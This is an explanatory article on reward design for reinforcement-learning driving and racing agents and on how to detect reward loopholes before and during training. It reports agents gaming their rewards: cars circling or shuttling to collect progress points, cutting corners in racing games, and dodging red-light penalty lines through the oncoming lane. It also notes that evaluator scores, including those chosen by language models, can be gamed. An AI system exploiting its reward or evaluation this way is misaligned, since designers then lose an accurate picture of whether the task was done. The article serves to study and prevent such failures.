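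Sideways movement can be good driving. *Race to Recovery* rewards progress along the centre line, penalises leaving the track and prescribes no driving style. Its cars learned to drift through corners, which is the fastest technique on a slippery surface.

The choice of reference line can affect the result too. Evans and colleagues measured progress along both the centre line and a line with as little curvature as possible. They expected the smoother line to produce faster laps, but on an empty track laps took 9.6 seconds with it and 8.5 with the centre line. TMRL, a system for learning the racing game TrackMania, takes its reference line from a single human run, according to Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I*. Such a line can include the driver's detours and mistakes.

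### Blocked roads and goals behind the car

A blocked road may require the car to reverse. As in the dead end described earlier, a signed measure of progress penalises reversing until the car gets through.

A detour through side streets can be harder still. If the car rejoins the route 100 metres beyond the blockage, a 20-metre search window may still cover only the area around its old position, so a legitimate detour would earn nothing. Under CaRL's rules in CARLA, the episode would end if the detour took the car 30 metres from the route, or after 90 seconds if the car waited. The car may still be able to pass in the oncoming lane. It earns no reward there, but on a 1,000-metre route, it loses only 2 of the 100 points by driving 20 metres in that lane.

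Jaeger and colleagues report that other cars in nuPlan regularly blocked the road and held CaRL up when the simulator let them react to their surroundings. CaRL completed 91.3% of the route on average in this reactive traffic and 94.4% when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements.

An agent may also fail to turn round because it has rarely practised doing so. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents for reaching a goal and penalised them for collisions and leaving the road. When they placed the goals behind 27 agents in 13 scenes, the success rate fell from 100% to 53.5%. The reward contained no progress term, so a penalty for moving away from the goal can't have caused the failures. Only 1.86% of the goals in the training data had been behind the car. After 15 minutes of further training on the same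 13 scenes, all the agents reached their goals, though they may just have learned those particular scenes.

Sisask and colleagues saw something similar on CARLA routes. Their cars left the route in 45% of the scenarios and got stuck in 17%. They often left it when stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. One car began turning right towards its waypoint, then swerved back onto the main road. Some stuck cars had stopped in the middle of tight turns they had room to complete. Sisask and colleagues suspect these turns were too unlike those on the Tartu map.

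### CaRL's missed exits and rear-end collisions

Jaeger and colleagues report two main failures in CARLA. CaRL misses motorway exits, and other cars hit it from behind after running a red light. Neither failure looks like an agent gaming its reward.

The missed exits probably come from a change to what the agent sees. An earlier version saw its planned lane marked along the whole route and followed the markings closely, even where the reward allowed it to choose another lane. As a result, it changed lanes at fixed places, sometimes into other cars. Jaeger and colleagues then marked the route only inside junctions and gave the agent a wider view.

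In a test with 10 million training steps, collisions with vehicles fell from 1.41 to 0.91 per kilometre. But the cars started taking wrong turns, and average route completion fell from 94% to 63%. Training on 300 million steps with larger batches raised route completion to 82%. The agent gains nothing by missing an exit, because the episode then ends and the agent loses the reward for the rest of the route.

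In one example of a rear-end collision, a car runs a red light at high speed and hits CaRL from behind. CaRL tries to escape into the oncoming lane but accelerates too slowly. CARLA counts such collisions as the agent's fault. Route completion measures only how far CaRL got, so it can't show whether CaRL could have avoided the crash.

### Why nuPlan needed a survival bonus

Every nuPlan run lasts 15 seconds, even if the car completes its route sooner. A car rewarded only for route completion can earn nothing more once it finishes, so it then has little reason to avoid a crash. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents trained this way drove aggressively, making quick progress and paying less attention to collisions.

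They added a constant reward for every step the car survives:

new reward = (1 − s) × old reward + s × 100/N

Here s is the share of the reward given for survival (it does not denote the car's position), and N is the number of steps. With s = 0.6 and N = 150, the car earns 0.4 points for each step it survives, and completing the route is worth 40 points instead of 100. The maximum total is still 100.

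Suppose a car completes its route after 100 steps without other penalties and then crashes. The old reward works out to 99 points, because the crash subtracts only the terminal penalty of 1. The new reward works out to about 80, compared with 100 for a car that never crashes.

A reward for surviving is safe here because the run continues after the agent arrives. If arriving ended the run, the agent could earn a discounted total of 40 points at γ = 0.99 by waiting forever just short of the destination, far more than it would earn for driving the last few metres.

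*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* describes another solution, removing each car from the simulation when it reaches its goal. The car then can't behave badly after arriving, but it also has no reason to arrive at a speed that would let it continue safely.

### Shortcuts and other documented exploits

The clearest recent exploit in self-play involves red lights. Sisask and colleagues represent a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalise cars for crossing it. Some cars learned to drive round the line through the oncoming lane, so they could continue towards their waypoints without the penalty. About 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected happened this way. Most of the others occurred because their definition of running a light differs from CARLA's. The researchers suggest an extra penalty for driving through the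 junction while the light is red.

In racing, the documented problem is cutting corners. A reward based on position along the track credits the car with the whole corner even if it crosses the grass. In a hypothetical hairpin with a radius of 20 metres, the track is about 63 metres long and the straight line across is 40 metres. A car that cuts across is therefore credited with the same progress for less than two-thirds of the distance, unless the software rejects the jump in track position or the designer penalises leaving the track.

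In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) saw agents gain an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. A language model had written the agents' reward functions from a short description of the task, so the shortcuts can't be attributed to a progress term alone. In response, the researchers added off-course time to their evaluation and ranked an agent last if it exceeded a limit on either that time or contact with other cars. All ten final agents stayed within both limits when a person commented on the agents between rounds of reward writing, but only three of ten did when a language model gave the comments.

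*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) combines its progress reward with penalties for taking shortcuts and for using barriers to change direction quickly. The penalties suggest that the designers expected these tricks, but they don't show that the agents had tried them. Earlier agents trained by Fuchs and colleagues did scrape along walls instead of braking. None of these racing studies reports agents that slalomed for reward or rocked back and forth over the start line.

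A high progress figure can also mislead people evaluating an agent, because going further than a human driver doesn't necessarily mean driving better. Waymax, a simulator based on recorded traffic, compares a car's progress with that of the human driver in the recording. The two models that Sisask and colleagues trained averaged 207% and 162% on this measure, while GIGAFLOW, the earlier self-play system they were trying to reproduce, averaged 146%. The order was reversed for the overall scores, which also reflect safety. The two models scored 93.6% and 96.4%, and GIGAFLOW scored 99.2%.

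Waymax results can also mislead because some researchers give their agents information from the human driver's recorded path. Jaeger and colleagues point out that this happens because the route information needed for proper simulation is not public. In GIGAFLOW's case, the recorded information could reveal which lane the human chose. In V-Max, another system for training driving agents, it could reveal the path in such fine detail that the agent has little to work out about where to steer.

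## How can a designer find the fault before and during training?

Simple arithmetic reveals many of the loops in the earlier examples before any training. The designer writes down a few closed drives and runs each one through the reward code. Useful drives are a tight circle, a shuttle back and forth over a waypoint, a lap of a city block, a reverse over the start line, and a missed turn that triggers a new route. Using the code instead of the formula also exposes clipping and other details the formula may leave out.

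If driving a loop earns a positive total reward, and more than a parked car would earn in the same time, the reward encourages looping. The comparison with a parked car matters when the designer discounts rewards. In the potential-based shaping example, a lap earned 1.97 points, but standing still earned the same, so the car gained nothing by looping.

The designer can also check whether the route caps the total reward. An easy test is to double the time limit and see whether the maximum reward rises. On the 1,000-metre road, the maximum from the speed reward rises from 1,000 to 2,000 points, while the maximum from signed progress stays at 100. CaRL's reward also passes, because a whole route is worth 100 points. This test should leave out discounting, which caps the total reward regardless of the route.

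Scoring scripted behaviour with the reward can expose loopholes that seem unlikely when reading its definition. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems in which language models write rewards and revise them after seeing how the trained agents behave. In some of its tests, a simulated humanoid robot has to walk or crawl. Two simple scripts, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned about as much of the benchmark's own reward as the high-scoring trained policies.

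### Comparing trips that people can rank

Knox and colleagues recommend choosing two trips that almost everyone would rank the same way, then checking that the better one has the higher return. A single wrong ranking shows that the reward is flawed, and the flaw is serious if people strongly prefer the trip with the lower return.

They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers they examined most closely allowed this comparison; in the tenth, collisions appeared to be impossible. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return, although one of these was for a racing game, where ordinary safety standards don't apply. The other two ranked the pair correctly but were still lenient about crashes. One would favour driving over staying parked even if the car crashed about once every kilometre.

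The same method works for circling. The table applies two of the published rewards to a 1,000-metre route with a 360-second time limit. Knox and colleagues estimated the first three returns, assuming the successful car drives at 60 km/h. The circling returns are new calculations for a car that laps a 500-metre block at 30 km/h. They leave out discounting and steering penalties.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Success in 60 s | Circling for 60 s | Circling for 360 s |
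|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | 18,000 | 108,000 |

CIRL's reward gives points for speed at every step and none for arrival. Over the same 60 seconds, circling earns half as much as a successful drive, but only because the car is slower. Over the full time limit, circling earns three times as much, so a designer needs to make both comparisons. Steering penalties would not change the result, because losing 20 points per step for three seconds at every corner would reduce the circling return by only about 13%. These figures describe the reward, not the behavior of CIRL's cars.

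Once training has produced some odd behaviour, the designer can compare the observed trip with a minimally corrected one. Suppose a log shows a car on a 500-metre route making three laps of 12 steps each before driving on to its destination. Each lap ends where it began, so the designer can cut out all three and the car could still drive the remaining trip. A speed reward of one point per step gives the original trip 136 points and the corrected trip 100, so it has a loophole. A signed progress reward gives both trips 100 points without discounting, and gives the corrected trip more with discounting.

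Abouelazm and colleagues consider it impractical to check by hand for every unintended incentive in complex driving. They suggest that software that generates critical traffic scenarios could be a first step towards automatic checks.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn rankings into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of trips, and the software ranks the same pairs by return. If the rankings agree on P pairs and disagree on Q, the score is

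(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose a person ranks four trips from best to worst: arriving, staying parked, circling until the time limit, and crashing halfway. On the 1,000-metre road, the speed reward gives these trips 100, 0, 1,000 and 50 points, respectively. The two rankings agree on three of the six pairs of trips and disagree on the other three, so the score is 0. Signed progress with a 60-point crash penalty gives the trips 100, 0, 0 and −10 points, for a score of 0.91.

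A reward with a high score can still have a loophole. If a person ranks 20 trips and puts circling second from last, a reward that puts circling first but keeps the rest in the person's order scores 0.81. The designer should therefore also look at the individual disagreements between the reward's ranking and the person's.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, who chose between rewards for a small grid task. When they had access to the score, their success rate at choosing rewards that led to good policies rose by 41%. Ranking trips takes work, though. In a later study with a simulated lunar lander, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), an expert reviewed 148 pairs of video clips.

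*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes CARD, a method that stores trips from earlier rounds and checks, before training, whether each new reward ranks successes above failures. The check can catch a reward that favors circling only if a stored trip contains circling, so a designer may need to add a scripted one.

A designer can also generate imaginary trips that a learned reward would score highly and show them to a person, as in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). In a simple navigation task, other methods learned rewards that wrongly gave high scores for continuing past the goal. The imaginary trips helped correct such errors before the agent acted on them.

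### Searching a road graph for positive loops

Software can also find loops that the designer has not thought of. In a constructed example, a car starts at A and its destination is D. B is a waypoint and C is a side street. The car loses 1 point for each move, gains 5 every time it enters B, and gains 10 when it arrives at D.

| Move | Reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4 | −4 |
| B to C | −1 | 1 |
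| C to A | −1 | 1 |
| B to D | 9 | −9 |

The lap from A through B and C back to A earns 2 points. Bellman–Ford, a standard algorithm for finding the routes with the lowest total weight through a network, can detect this loop if the designer uses the negated rewards as weights. A loop with a positive total reward then becomes a negative cycle, a loop whose total weight is below zero, and each extra lap lowers the route's total weight.

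The algorithm starts with a cost of 0 at A and no known route to the other places. In each pass, it goes through the moves in the order above and updates a place's cost whenever a move gives a route there with a lower cost.

| After pass | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −4 | −3 | −13 |
| 2 | −4 | −6 | −5 | −15 |
| 3 | −6 | −8 | −7 | −17 |
| 4 | −8 | −10 | −9 | −19 |

With four places, a route that visits none of them twice has at most three moves. Three passes would therefore be enough to find every lowest cost if there were no negative cycle. The fourth pass still lowers the costs, so there must be a negative cycle. If the software records which move last lowered each cost, it can trace the loop backwards from B to A, then to C, and back to B.

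If leaving B for C subtracts the 5 points, a lap loses 3 points. The second pass then leaves the costs unchanged.

This search can find a positive loop even when circling is not the best policy, because it ignores discounting. In the original example with γ = 0.99, circling forever from A is worth about 68 points and driving through B to D is worth about 13. With γ = 0.9, circling is worth about 8 and driving to D about 12. Bellman–Ford also assumes that each move has one certain outcome, so it can't account for a lap that sometimes ends in a crash.

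Value iteration handles both problems on a small graph. It repeatedly updates the value of each place, using the discounted rewards and the probability of each outcome, until the values settle. The designer can then check whether the resulting policy reaches the destination.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues used value iteration to check rewards written by 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The task was set in a grid called Hungry Thirsty, where an agent should eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when food and water were in opposite corners. A driving reward likewise needs checking on several maps, including some with long distances between rewards.

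Real driving is harder to represent as a graph because position, speed and heading vary continuously, so software has to divide them into cells. A road 1,000 metres long and 14 metres wide, with one-metre squares, 36 headings and 10 speeds, has about 5 million cells. Larger cells reduce that number, but they can hide a short back-and-forth movement or create a false loop by linking movements that a real car can't combine. The cells must also record which waypoints the car has collected. Otherwise, a waypoint that gives a reward only once will appear to give one every time.

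### What to measure during training

An agent may still find a loop that these checks miss, so the designer should log how it moves during training. The table gives calculated values for four cars on the 1,000-metre road. The straight and weaving cars reach the destination, and the weaving car swings 1 metre to each side every 20 metres. The other two cars first drive 490 metres. The circling car then makes 20 left-hand laps with a radius of 15 metres, while the shuttling car drives forward 20 metres and reverses 20 metres, 20 times.

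| Measure | Straight | Circling | Shuttling | Weaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net route progress ÷ distance driven | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Crossings of the 500-metre waypoint | 1 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Visits to the busiest 10-metre stretch | 1 | about 40 | about 20 | 1 |
| Left turning minus right turning | 0° | 7,200° | 0° | 0° |
| Left and right turning added together | 0° | 7,200° | 0° | about 3,500° |

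No single measure catches every kind of circling or oscillation. Measuring how much a car turns misses one that drives back and forth, and the progress ratio barely changes when a car weaves. Subtracting right turns from left turns misses a car that drives in figures of eight.

Another warning sign is a return that rises while route completion stays flat. For example, an agent's average return might rise from 80 to 600 points between two tests while it still completes about half the route. But looping doesn't always earn more than a good trip. In the boat race by Leike and colleagues, moving back and forth earned as much as sailing round the track, so a designer could tell them apart only by counting net laps.

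Normal driving can set off false alarms. A roundabout or a spiral ramp in a car park can add several hundred degrees of turning, and parking often requires a car to cover the same few metres several times. Designers can subtract the turning that the route requires and exclude parking manoeuvres from the measures. They can also set the alarm to go off only when a car has kept moving for, say, a minute without reaching a new furthest point.

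Watching videos is not always enough. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated how well robots completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 for robot-arm tasks but only 0.26 for humanoid tasks, where details such as forward speed were hard to judge by eye. Mild weaving may be similarly hard to see.

These measures work best as tests kept out of the reward. In a study for *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed rewards for simplified driving tasks. The researchers counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping, but did not add these tests to the reward. By contrast, *Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) penalises an agent for returning to a state it has already visited, to help it explore. A permanent penalty of this kind in a driving reward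 could also discourage a car from reversing out of a dead end.

### The case against tuning by trial and error

Knox and colleagues argue that the reward defines the problem, so a designer shouldn't change it just to make one algorithm look successful, for example by tuning its weights until a car stops circling. If researchers later use the tuned reward to compare algorithms, the comparison will tend to favour the one they used for tuning.

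Experiments by Booth and colleagues also support the warning that a tuned reward may fail in a new setting. They trained agents on Hungry Thirsty with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task. When they changed γ from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.07).

The study's 30 participants also tuned rewards by hand. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had tried but not submitted a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Most participants chose rewards by judging how good each situation was on its own, and few considered how the rewards would add up over time. One participant's reward made it best for the agent to stay at the water and drink forever, much like a car that keeps collecting the same waypoint. The study used only one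 small task and one-hour sessions, so these proportions may not apply to driving projects.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune a separate shaping reward, because shaping is part of the solution, not the problem. A designer may also change the main reward after the agent's behaviour has changed their understanding of what the task should measure. For example, a designer who sees circling might realise that they had rewarded distance driven when they wanted net route progress. Correcting that would be legitimate, but raising a steering penalty until one agent stops circling would not.

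Language models can now do much of this tuning. Many of the systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* judge trained agents by a score separate from their training reward. But that score can have loopholes too. In the walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. If a system chose driving rewards by the average speed of the trained cars, it could select a reward that makes them circle.
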